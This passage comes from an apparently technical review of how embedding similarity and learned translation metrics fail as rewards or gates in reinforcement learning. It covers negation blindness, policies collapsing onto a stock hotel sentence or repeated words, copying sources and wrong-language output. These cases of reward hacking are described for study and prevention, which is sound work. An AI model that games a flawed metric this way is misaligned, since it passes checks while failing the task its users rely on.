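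The second repair added the Jaccard index to the gate, using a logistic regression on cosine and overlap. Frias predicted that it would work. It scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the separately written set. In the first set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while harmful edits averaged 0.65, so low overlap was a fairly good sign of faithfulness. In the second set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.06 and 0.79, so low overlap no longer helped much in identifying them.

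A correction for wording works only while the relation between wording and meaning stays the same, and here a new writing session was enough to change it. This is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy changes how it writes with every update, so a correction fitted to the starting policy's rewrites could stop working during the run.

The third repair was an entailment model that reads both texts together. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, where the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be moderately useful or useless there. Entailment is closer to what the hospital wants than similarity, but a classifier learns it from examples. Frias cites a 2020 analysis by Hossain and colleagues, who found so little negation in the standard entailment datasets that a model could score well without accounting for it.

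Role reversal is a related problem. "The nurse informs the doctor" and "The doctor informs the nurse" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1. Frias points to PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled words. Models failed on it until they had trained on such pairs.

### Negation in recent embeddings

Encoders have improved much since BERT, mostly on benchmarks that reward finding texts on the same topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how well recent encoders handle negation. One example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine similarity to the original than they gave the paraphrase. The ninth gave both 0.95.

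Cao then sorted a standard set of sentence pairs into five groups by human similarity rating and tested whether the encoders placed each first sentence closer to its partner or to an automatically negated copy of itself. In the least similar group, the negated copy was closer 99% of the time, as expected, because the partner was about something else. The negated copy was also closer in 52% of pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8 and in about 23% of those rated 0.8 to 1. On average, then, these encoders place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a sentence that people consider roughly equivalent.

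Automatic negation leaves nearly all of a sentence's words in place, so Cao's comparison doesn't separate the effects of wording and meaning, a problem Frias warned about. The comparison gives a fair idea of how a gate would handle such edits, but it can't show how much information about negation the vectors contain.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, provide better evidence that the vectors contain information the cosine doesn't measure. They represented each sentence with different vectors, including the average of its token vectors and the model's own summary vector. In Electra, an encoder from the BERT family, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet they did about equally well on a large set of linguistic tests. A network trained to recognize sentence structure from one type of vector could also recognize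 it from the other. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine doesn't capture.

Cao's proposed fix changes the weights. The cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension k of the vectors. For a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N, let vₖ be the contribution of dimension k to

cos(T, P) − cos(T, N)

and let v̄ₖ be its average over many such triplets, scaled so that the largest average is 1. Each dimension then gets the weight

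wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ)

where a larger a gives more weight to the dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations. The encoder itself stays as it was. Cao reports significant improvements on simple and complex negation tests and recommends keeping the original weights for tasks that depend on topic. Other researchers have trained encoders directly on negated and hedged sentences. Frias's experience with the overlap correction is a good reason to test any such fix on text from a different author before using it as a gate.

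### Learned translation metrics

In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET to choose among many sampled translations of each sentence and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET further on artificial examples didn't fully fix this.

More recent tests cover a wider range of errors. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) defined eight types of error with help from experts who had reviewed machine translations of 150 passages. They made 1,031 pairs by matching ordinary translations with copies that contained a single error, and another 334 pairs with harmless changes. A good metric should lower its score for the errors and keep it the same for the harmless changes.

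No metric reliably penalized a wrong tense or a wrong rank, such as "king" for "duke". COMET, xCOMET and MetricX all penalized missing subjects and objects. MetricX penalized wrong pronouns most strongly, as when "He might occupy the place of a prince" became "I might". MetricX and xCOMET also penalized wrong words, such as "pigeon" for "crow", but COMET did not. MetricX did best overall, which Quinjica and colleagues attribute to the artificial errors in its training data.

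Quinjica and colleagues standardized the score drops within each metric, which normally involves subtracting that metric's average drop. They read a negative result as a preference for the faulty translation, but after such a subtraction it would mean only a smaller drop than average. The results for chrF, the character-overlap score, fit the second reading. Output in the wrong language has a standardized drop of +2.55, while other changes, both harmful and harmless, cluster slightly below zero.

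Comparing errors with harmless changes under the same metric is safer. COMET lowers its score about equally for a wrong rank (−0.50) and for the harmless addition of a name in Chinese characters (−0.49). Its result for a wrong word is −0.17, which suggests a slight reaction, whereas Quinjica and colleagues saw a failure. The texts are also very different from the metrics' training data, and the two annotators who vetted the pairs agreed only 67% of the time.

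*AskQE* concerns modern languages and compares errors with a more demanding kind of harmless change, the synonym. *AskQE* (2025) gives the following scores for the source-only versions of xCOMET, where higher is better, and MetricX, where lower is better:

| Edit to the translation | xCOMET, Spanish | MetricX, Spanish | xCOMET, French | MetricX, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless synonym | 0.882 | 3.3 | 0.845 | 3.7 |
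| Addition that changes the meaning | 0.885 | 2.5 | 0.842 | 2.9 |
| Critical omission | 0.870 | 3.5 | 0.830 | 3.7 |
| Critical alteration | 0.712 | 6.5 | 0.573 | 6.7 |

Both metrics penalize alterations heavily. They penalize omissions barely more than synonyms, and MetricX penalizes the harmful additions less than synonyms. In translations into Hindi, however, xCOMET ranked additions and omissions clearly below synonyms. So a metric can react to an omission, as Quinjica and colleagues found, and still be a poor gate, because a threshold strict enough to reject the typical omission in Spanish or French would also reject many synonyms. Replacing hard words with easier synonyms is much of what a simplification policy is supposed to do.

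Metrics that mark where the errors are, such as xCOMET, would only partly solve this problem. At WMT in 2025, the two xCOMET models found only about 12% of the text that human annotators had marked as wrong, weighted for severity, while a second human annotator found 48%. Lavie et al. report average F1 scores, out of 100, of 12 to 13 for xCOMET, 13.5 for the best competing system and 47 for the second annotator. People disagree a lot about where an error begins and ends, but the automatic systems were still far behind them.

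#### Challenge sets

WMT also invites researchers to build *challenge sets*, collections of examples designed to make metrics fail. The 2025 round included four:

- CoDrift has translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Source-only metrics, including MetricX and the source-only COMET, often gave them high scores.
- GAMBIT+ pairs masculine and feminine translations of sentences that leave a worker's gender open. All the systems analyzed scored the two versions differently, by under 4% for some and over 100% for one. Most favored the masculine version overall, with the opposite pattern in many jobs stereotypically associated with women.
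- SSA-MTE covers 11 language pairs with African languages. Most systems' correlations with human ratings were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa they were around 0.1.
- In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested poor translations and corner cases such as empty strings. Some metrics gave unexpected scores to the empty strings.

GAMBIT+ matters for constraints even though neither the masculine nor the feminine version is a mistranslation. If the masculine version passes a gate and the feminine one fails, training will favor masculine translations for reasons unrelated to the source.

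WMT (2026) added a task closer to what a side constraint does, asking participants to decide whether a translation is free of errors instead of only scoring or annotating it. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page also lists QEbreak, a pre-registered audit of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently, and a new benchmark of gender bias across occupations.

#### What a COMET threshold means

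Whether a translation passes a COMET threshold also depends on the software version and the arithmetic precision used to compute the score. Zouhar and colleagues ran two versions of the COMET software on the same English-to-German translations and got averages of 0.796 and 0.837. They also ran the metric in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a tempting way to save time when training requires many scores. The average for English to German rose from 0.822 to 0.852, which would have moved it above a threshold of 0.85 with no change to the translations, and the correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.274 to 0.109.

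The metric's scores also depend on its training data. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest quarter of the English-to-German ratings, the average score of the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, partly because the translation systems differed in quality. A developer who uses one threshold for every language pair is probably setting a stricter standard for some pairs than for others.

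Fluency raises the score even when a translation is unrelated to the source. For random German sentences, COMET averaged 0.373 when they were fluent and 0.244 when their words were shuffled, so fluency added 0.13. In English to Chinese it added only about 0.015. Empty translations averaged 0.335 in German, and in most language pairs about one real translation in 400 scored lower than an empty translation of the same source.

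#### False passes in ordinary output

Constructed errors show that false passes exist, but not how often a good system produces them. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) gives some indication by comparing four translation metrics with a checklist of whether a translated message does its job in a conversation. Among translations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that a metric ranked in its top quarter, 10.3% to 12.2%, depending on the metric, scored 0.6 or less on the checklist. In the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% scored at least 0.9. The true share of false passes may well be lower, because a model judge applied the checklist and a message can fail in a conversation without a change of meaning.

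If 10.3% of accepted outputs were false passes, and these occurred independently, a group of 16 accepted outputs would contain at least one false pass 82% of the time.

Within a single system's output, the correlation between the metrics and the checklist collapsed as the translation systems improved. Metrics are good at catching gross failures, which strong systems rarely produce. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a similar problem with xCOMET on the WMT 2024 test set, which current systems have nearly solved for widely spoken languages. Real errors are now so rare on that test set that score differences depend more on which wording the metric scores higher. A policy that starts from a strong translation model begins training at this level of quality, where the metrics are less reliable.

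### What each kind of score catches

The following table combines the results for different types of error. It leaves out entailment models because Frias gives only a combined result for all types of edit. "Catches" means a clear penalty, and "weak" means a small or inconsistent one. GEMBA, in the last column, is a language model prompted to rate translations.

| Change of meaning | Embedding similarity | Learned translation metrics | Prompted judge (GEMBA) |
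|---|---|---|---|
| Negation or reversal | Misses at usual thresholds; the best encoders catch most reversals when wording is matched | Untested in these comparisons | Untested |
| Weaker obligation | Misses | Untested | Untested |
| Changed quantity | Misses | COMET weak | Untested |
| Omission | Misses deleted constraints | Weak: a penalty, but close to that for a synonym | Misses |
| Harmful addition | Untested | xCOMET and MetricX weak | Untested |
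| Wrong word | Untested | xCOMET and MetricX catch; COMET weak | Catches |
| Wrong pronoun | Untested | MetricX catches; COMET and xCOMET miss | Weak |
| Wrong rank or title | Untested | All miss | Misses |
| Wrong tense | Untested | All miss | Misses |
| Fluent drift away from the source | Untested | Source-only COMET and MetricX often miss | Untested |

Many cells say "untested", and a policy is free to explore those as well. Suppose T is the set of meaning-changing edits in a test and Y the set of all meaning-changing outputs that the policy can produce, including those in T. Among the outputs that pass the gate,

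highest main reward in Y ≥ highest main reward in T

because a larger set can only have a higher maximum. The best false pass in a fixed test is therefore a lower bound on the best one available to the policy.

The errors in a test set can differ greatly from those a policy makes when it is trained against the score. Test pairs usually contain one error each, so that researchers can tell which change moved the score. A policy can combine several small errors, or offset the points lost to an error by making the sentence more fluent than the original. Test writers also choose which categories of error to include. Frias examined the tests that came with four software components of this kind and found no pair that shared its wording but led to opposite decisions. Amrhein and Sennrich's method depends less on such choices, because researchers use the metric to select translations and then inspect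 those for errors.

The bound applies to the outputs a policy can find. Whether the policy learns to produce them depends on how often it writes them during training and how much main reward they receive.

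## Training that collapses onto meaningless high-scoring text

The false passes described so far stay close to the source but get part of it wrong. Training can also make a policy *collapse*, meaning that its outputs get high scores but have little or nothing to do with the texts it should be translating or rewriting.

Suppose the hospital's policy generates eight rewrites of every instruction, and the developer trains it to imitate the highest-scoring one. About one rewrite in 1,000 is the stock sentence "Our friendly staff are always happy to help", which outscores every real rewrite because of a flaw in the score. About 0.8% of the groups of eight contain this sentence, so it makes up 0.8% of the outputs the policy learns to imitate. If the policy imitates them perfectly, that share grows to 6% in the second round, 40% in the third and 98% in the fourth. Real policies change more slowly,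 but the pattern is similar. The average score rises throughout the run, and for much of it hardly anything seems wrong.

A stock sentence also spreads more easily than an ordinary false pass. Changing "daily" to "weekly" only works on instructions that contain "daily", but the stock sentence gets a high score on every instruction, so all the training examples push the policy toward it. Once all eight outputs are the stock sentence, their scores no longer differ, and the reward can't move the policy away from it.

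The experiments below used the score as a reward rather than a constraint, which pushed the policy more strongly toward high scores. But a constraint also fails if a stock sentence clears its threshold for every source text, because the policy can then output the most readable such sentence regardless of what the source means.

### One hotel sentence for hundreds of sources

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained small translation models from scratch in six directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then continued with minimum risk training on 12 candidate translations per sentence, once for each of seven rewards: BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and two versions of UniTE. BARTScore is based on the probability that a pretrained text generator gives to one text after reading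 another. UniTE is a learned translation metric, and one version used only the reference while the other also used the source.

For each reward, they took the model with the highest score on that reward and recorded how the other metrics had changed. These are the results for English to German:

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
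|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −15% | −4% |

A drop of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative. Optimizing for BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero.

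For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the policy trained on BLEURT produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff twice and contains the nonword "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). Another 386 outputs differed from it only in one capital letter, so these two texts made up 36% of the test output. BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." A constraint requiring a BLEURT score of at least 0.85 would have accepted the hotel text for the first two references.

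BARTScore led to a different kind of nonsense. From German to English, the most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Training with BARTScore collapsed in all six directions except Finnish to English. Training with BLEURT failed only in translation out of English, where BLEU fell by 97% into Chinese and 51% into Finnish. In the three directions into English, BLEU fell by at most 7% and COMET rose.

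Training on BERTScore or COMET did not collapse in any translation direction. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 3% to 15%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to translations that keep the meaning but are worded differently from the reference. That is plausible for COMET, but the 39% loss of BLEU with UniTE could more easily include real damage to the translations, and the experiment had no human ratings to check this. Yan and colleagues also point out that this method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

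#### Two proposed causes

The German–English training data contain many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." Yan and colleagues argue that this made hotel sentences easy for the translation model to produce. BLEURT's training data also come from translation corpora, which may be why it scored such sentences so highly. Yan and colleagues didn't test these explanations by retraining either model without the reviews. BLEURT training did not collapse for German to English, which used the same corpus, so frequent sentences in the data can't be the whole explanation.

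They blame BARTScore's design, which equates quality with probability under a text generator. A repeated simple word is very easy to predict, so it scores well. They also tried rewarding only the probability of the reference given the translation. The policy then learned to add a meaningless suffix to its translations, because a correct translation with the suffix scored no lower than one without it.

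#### Two repairs

Both repairs give the policy a reason to stay close to the words of the reference, or at least to satisfy more than one metric. Yan and colleagues tested them on English to German with BLEURT. One adds the ordinary translation loss to the training objective:

L = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (negative log-likelihood of the reference)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics improved. Stopping the original training before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

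The other repair combines BLEURT with a second metric, so that a stock sentence has to score well on both. Combining it with BERTScore kept the word-based scores nearly level, and combining it with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. Repetition lowers the entropy of the output sentences, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 are different. The collapsed policy's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as an even spread over only 96 sentences. Both combinations brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits.

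That shows the repetition had stopped, but not that each translation matched its source. The gains in COMET and UniTE are also weak evidence, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE builds on the same pretrained model as COMET.

### Wrong languages and wrong lengths

Quality estimation uses no reference translation, which removes one check on the output. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used it to train Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion. As in the hospital example, they sampled eight translations, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. They ran each model on well-resourced language pairs (English with Chinese and German) and less-resourced ones (Ukrainian with English and Czech).

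With an early source-only version of COMET as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four runs. A Chinese-to-English example shows why. A correct translation of a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky had a reward of 2.84. The heading in German, the wrong language, got 4.58, and an English version followed by an invented list of tips for responsible drinking got 5.60. Such errors were rare until late in the run, when they surged.

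The worst damage was to NLLB on the less-resourced languages. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and He and colleagues found that many of its outputs were in the wrong language. Yet COMET, the version that uses a reference, rose by 2.4 points. The two metrics diverged even more on Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1. A developer who monitored this run with COMET would have thought it was going well. COMET was closely related to the reward, and its use of a reference translation did not make it a sufficient check.

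He and colleagues then excluded every candidate that was in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source was outside a set range. With this rule, NLLB's BLEURT score on the same languages rose to 65.9. The reward grew more slowly, and in one run it fell while BLEURT improved. The rule made little difference in runs that had not collapsed without it. Human evaluators also preferred the results of training with the rule. But the rule only catches failures that someone has already seen and can describe. Invented content of normal length in the right language would still get through, and automatic language identification is unreliable for some rare languages.

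### Copying the source

A policy can also fail by copying the source text, which preserves the meaning but translates nothing. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on school mathematics problems in languages other than English. The model translated each problem into English and then solved it, and GRPO rewarded both steps. When xCOMET supplied the translation reward, Qwen learned to copy the problem word for word instead of translating it.

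To evaluate the translations, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate them from 0 to 100:

| Language of the problem | Qwen before training | Qwen, xCOMET reward | Qwen, COMETKIWI reward | Llama before training | Llama, xCOMET reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.1 | 51.5 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 84.6 |
| Spanish | 87.3 | 51.5 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 87.9 |
| French | 85.9 | 54.9 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 85.3 |
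| Swahili | 7.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| Bengali | 58.6 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 72.5 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 59.4 | 76.1 |

Qwen got much worse only in the four languages written in the Latin alphabet. Of these, only Swahili was in its training data. Its scores for Russian and Chinese, which were also absent from training, barely changed. Qwen therefore probably learned to copy when training on Swahili, which it could hardly translate, and then began copying in European languages that it had translated well. If this explanation is right, a developer can't rule out a collapse by checking only the languages in the training data.

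The collapse did not show up in the reward for correct answers. That reward made up three quarters of the training signal for the translation, a mix Huang and colleagues chose partly to discourage gaming of the translation metric. But Qwen didn't need a translation to solve the problems. After training with xCOMET, it solved 45.3% of the Swahili problems even though its Swahili translations were rated at zero. A version trained without any translation reward solved 40.9%. In an earlier run, Qwen had translated a question about bolts of fiber for a robe as one about bird cages and still given the right answer.

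Qwen's average translation rating rose from 67.4 to 73.9 when the reward was COMETKIWI, which scores translations without a reference, but fell to 61.0 when it was xCOMET. A reward based on chrF++, a version of the character-overlap score that also counts words, raised the rating slightly more, to 74.6.

### Whether a fixed test can predict the exploit

A developer might hope to find such weaknesses before training by scoring some copied sources. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, ran a test of this kind on CometKiwi-XL, the metric that resisted copying in TAPO. Human reference translations averaged 0.55 and untranslated sources 0.23. They also replaced the beginning of each reference with the corresponding share of the source text, or simply deleted it:

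| Share of the reference removed | Source text in its place | Nothing in its place |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Copying a passage therefore earned no more than leaving it out. For this metric, the fixed test and the training run agree.

The WMT25 evidence on xCOMET would have been much less helpful. Kocmi and colleagues didn't put xCOMET through the same test, but they measured how metrics' scores correlated with the amount of copying in real translations. xCOMET had the strongest positive correlation, but it was only 0.061, so copying could account for less than 0.4% of the variation in its scores. Few developers would have taken that as a warning, yet Qwen learned to copy when trained with the same metric.

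One reason is that a policy can start copying the source text even if copying is rewarded on only a few kinds of input. The WMT25 sources were mostly English, while Qwen was translating into English from languages that included Swahili. The fixed test also compares copied text with a professional translation, whereas GRPO compares it with the policy's other attempts. If a weak policy's translations from Swahili score 0.15, a copy that scores 0.23 has a positive advantage, even though a good translation would score 0.55.

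A fixed test is still worth running, because scoring a few dozen translations that are in the wrong language or end with invented text could have exposed the errors that He and colleagues discovered during training. Comparing these scores with those of the starting policy's worst outputs is more informative. But a fixed test would not have revealed the hotel sentence, because nobody would have thought to include it. Yan and colleagues found it by training a policy and reading its outputs.

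### Runs that did not collapse

Several policies have been trained on similar scores without collapsing. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues rewarded translation models with the source-only version of COMET, which is closely related to the metric that ruined NLLB's output. They first used the metric to select the best few hundred thousand sentence pairs for training. BLEU rose from 35.5 to 36.0 for English to German and from 35.6 to 36.3 for English to French, while BLEURT stayed the same. Without this selection, BLEU for English to German did not collapse but fell from 35.0 to 34.2.

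In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues took their rewards from the same xCOMET model that led Qwen to copy. They rewarded each token according to whether xCOMET had tagged it as correct (8), a minor error (4), a major error (2) or a critical error (1). After PPO training on English to German, NLLB's BLEURT score was 77.6, compared with 76.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Two professional translators also rated the PPO translations higher. One translator's average rating rose from 64.5 to 66.9 out of 100, and the other's rose from 54.2 to 56.1.

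This is the best evidence that a policy can train on xCOMET and improve according to human raters. It is weaker evidence that rewarding single tokens prevents collapse, because training with one xCOMET reward for the whole sentence didn't collapse either and got similar ratings, 66.8 and 57.6. On longer English-to-German texts, however, the token-level version of another model, Tower, rated 2.3 points higher than the sentence-level version. Reward values also mattered. In English-to-French translation, training with values of 25, 5, 1 and 0 instead of 8, 4, 2 and 1 lowered even the xCOMET score, from 91.1 after ordinary fine-tuning to 84.6.

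For English to French, the preferred reward values lowered chrF from 67.6 to 60.1 while BLEU rose from 45.6 to 46.6. Ramos and colleagues attribute the drop in chrF to a shift toward accurate translations in different words, but such a shift would normally lower BLEU too, so the result remains puzzling. The human raters saw only German translations, so their ratings don't show whether the French ones were accurate.

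#### Embedding similarity as the main reward

The most surprising counterexample uses embedding similarity, which Frias found to be so insensitive to reversals and changed quantities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The main reward was the cosine similarity s between the output and a reference text, with a threshold τ:

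R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise

A second reward, R_lang, was 1 if the output was entirely in the right script and 0 if it mixed languages. The total reward was 1.5 R_sim + R_lang. The language check is therefore a weighted term, although Zhang and colleagues call it a hard constraint. A mixed-language output could still score higher overall than one in the right script if its R_sim were greater by more than two thirds of a point on a 0-to-1 scale. That is a large gap, so in practice the check probably worked much like a constraint.

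The policy did not collapse. In translation, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72, as expected, since training maximized it. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45, and headlines improved on a word-overlap measure. Text unrelated to the references would be unlikely to improve on either of these measures.

The language check seems to have been essential, even when the reward included a word-overlap score (BLEU). When Zhang and colleagues removed the check from a reward that combined BLEU and similarity, the final similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.23. They also report that the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without the check.

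It is less certain how well the policy preserved meaning. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, chose the reinforcement learning policy's headlines over those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, by 51% to 35%. In translation, where faithfulness to a source matters more, it chose the ordinary model by 59% to 34%. The study used no human raters. It shows that embedding similarity can guide training without causing a collapse, but not that the policy avoided the smaller errors that embedding similarity doesn't detect.

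### Conditions that separate the runs

The most useful comparisons are between runs with the same reward and opposite outcomes:

| Reward | Collapsed or badly damaged | Did not collapse | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (Yan and colleagues) | English to German | German to English | 5,750 training steps to the highest score, against 100 |
| Source-only COMET, less-resourced languages (He and colleagues) | NLLB | Llama 2 | 20 training rounds against 10, and a learning rate ten times as high |
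| xCOMET (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 | 5 passes through the data against 2, and a different mix of languages |

In all three pairs, the failed run was the longer one, which fits the late surge of errors but doesn't prove that length caused the failures. The step counts for BLEURT show when the score peaked, and a policy that outputs a stock sentence can keep raising its score long after a policy that hasn't collapsed has leveled off. Some of the extra length in that pair may therefore be a result of the collapse. In the other two pairs, the developers fixed the length in advance, but the models also differed. The successful runs with token-level xCOMET stopped once the rewards had stabilized, and the Tibetan run made a single pass through its data.

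Giving the metric a reference translation does not reliably prevent collapse. BLEURT had a reference and still scored the hotel sentence highly, while COMETKIWI had none and did not fail this way. It matters more whether the score depends on a detailed match with the reference. Training with BERTScore and chrF++, which compare tokens or characters, did not collapse in these experiments. A learned metric outputs its network's prediction, which can be high even when the candidate and the reference have nothing in common.

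The starting model also matters, but its average quality is a poor predictor of the outcome. On the less-resourced languages, NLLB and Llama 2 began with similar average BLEURT scores (59.4 and 58.6), but Llama 2 gained 11 points while NLLB lost 18. The contrast between Qwen and Llama 3.2 on Swahili is clearer evidence that the starting model matters. Llama's translations already rated 50 out of 100, so it could produce something better than a copy, while Qwen's rated 8. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 5,000 examples so that it could write usable Tibetan before reinforcement learning began.

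The role of the KL penalty is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared the same run with and without one. Huang and colleagues left it out for both Qwen and Llama, and only Qwen collapsed. The method used by He and colleagues also has no KL penalty, while the token-level xCOMET runs used PPO with KL control. The closest thing to a direct test is the likelihood term that rescued BLEURT training, but it keeps the policy near the reference translations rather than the starting model.

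A rough calculation suggests that a KL penalty should work well against stock sentences. Suppose the starting model would write an unrelated sentence of 30 tokens with a probability of 5% per token. If training makes this sentence 23% of the output, the hotel text's share, the penalty is about 88β each time the policy writes it. With β at 0.01, that is 0.88, far more than the sentence could gain on most scores between 0 and 1. The penalty for copying is much smaller. If the starting model already copies one source in 100, copying every time adds a penalty of only 4.6β, or 0.05. For a wrong dose that the starting model writes once in 1,000 rewrites, the penalty for writing it every time would be 0.07. Even with a β high enough to rule out the hotel sentence, both of these errors could therefore still gain more in score than they lose to the penalty.

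## Scores that overstate a real improvement

If a policy's meaning-preservation score rises by 0.10 during training and human raters find an improvement worth 0.04 on the same scale, the score overstates the gain by 0.06. Reading a few dozen outputs usually exposes a collapse but not an overstatement like this, because the text is good and may well be better than before training.

Some overstatement is to be expected when outputs are selected by a noisy score, because an output with an unusually high score tends to be both good and overrated. As in the calculation by Gao and colleagues, this noise reduces the real gain without making the outputs worse, but a developer who relies on the score will overestimate how well the policy preserves meaning.

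### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the problem a formal definition. An ordinary evaluation computes

q = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source text, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. *Metric interference* changes this to

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here the metric M′ has influenced the translation, and M′ either is M or shares some of its errors. A high q may then mean that the translation is good, or only that using M′ led to text that M scores highly.

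A metric interferes directly when it picks among finished outputs, and indirectly when it affects the model's weights, either by selecting the training data or by supplying a reward, as in reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more. Their experiments with data selection and with picking among outputs supported this, but they didn't test training on a reward.

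To compare ways of selecting training data, researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 sentence pairs out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best. From English to Chinese, the xCOMET-selected model scored 74.75 on xCOMET, compared with 73.23 for the CometKiwi-selected model, but on CometKiwi it scored 68.54, compared with 72.99. Both models also beat random selection on chrF, so they had probably improved, but the xCOMET and CometKiwi scores don't show which was better.

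### Picking translations with a metric

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* is a direct case, and it changes no weights at all. The system samples several candidate translations y₁, …, yₙ of one source. A metric compares each candidate with all the others, as if they were reference translations, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest average:

average score of yᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ)

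If 18 of 20 French translations of the tablet instruction have "twice daily" and two have "twice weekly", one of the 18 will usually be selected because it agrees with most of the others. The method works best when different candidates contain different errors. When many candidates share an error, their agreement makes a translation with that error more likely to be selected.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, found such a shared error. They collected translations from seven models and used metrics to pick one for each of 3,277 documents. A language identifier flagged 154 of the picks as the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. Choosing among the top three candidates by minimum Bayes risk still left 87, because several candidates were sometimes in the same wrong language.

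Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
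| Picked with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Picked with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| Picked with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

A published conversion from COMET gains to human preferences predicts that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time when the gain is over one point. Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high here, because the conversion assumes no interference. The drop in chrF doesn't prove the translations got worse, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap scores may even be biased against translations picked this way.

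The results for single sentences are more informative. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement not guided by any metric, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. Using COMET to pick translations instead reduced that share to about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. The same distortion appears between COMET and human ratings from WMT 2024, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on word overlap.

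Evaluating with a related metric only partly protects against overstated scores. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. The English-to-Chinese averages don't show this, because COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was used for selection. In the other three translation directions, scores on every learned metric improved regardless of which learned metric was used for selection.

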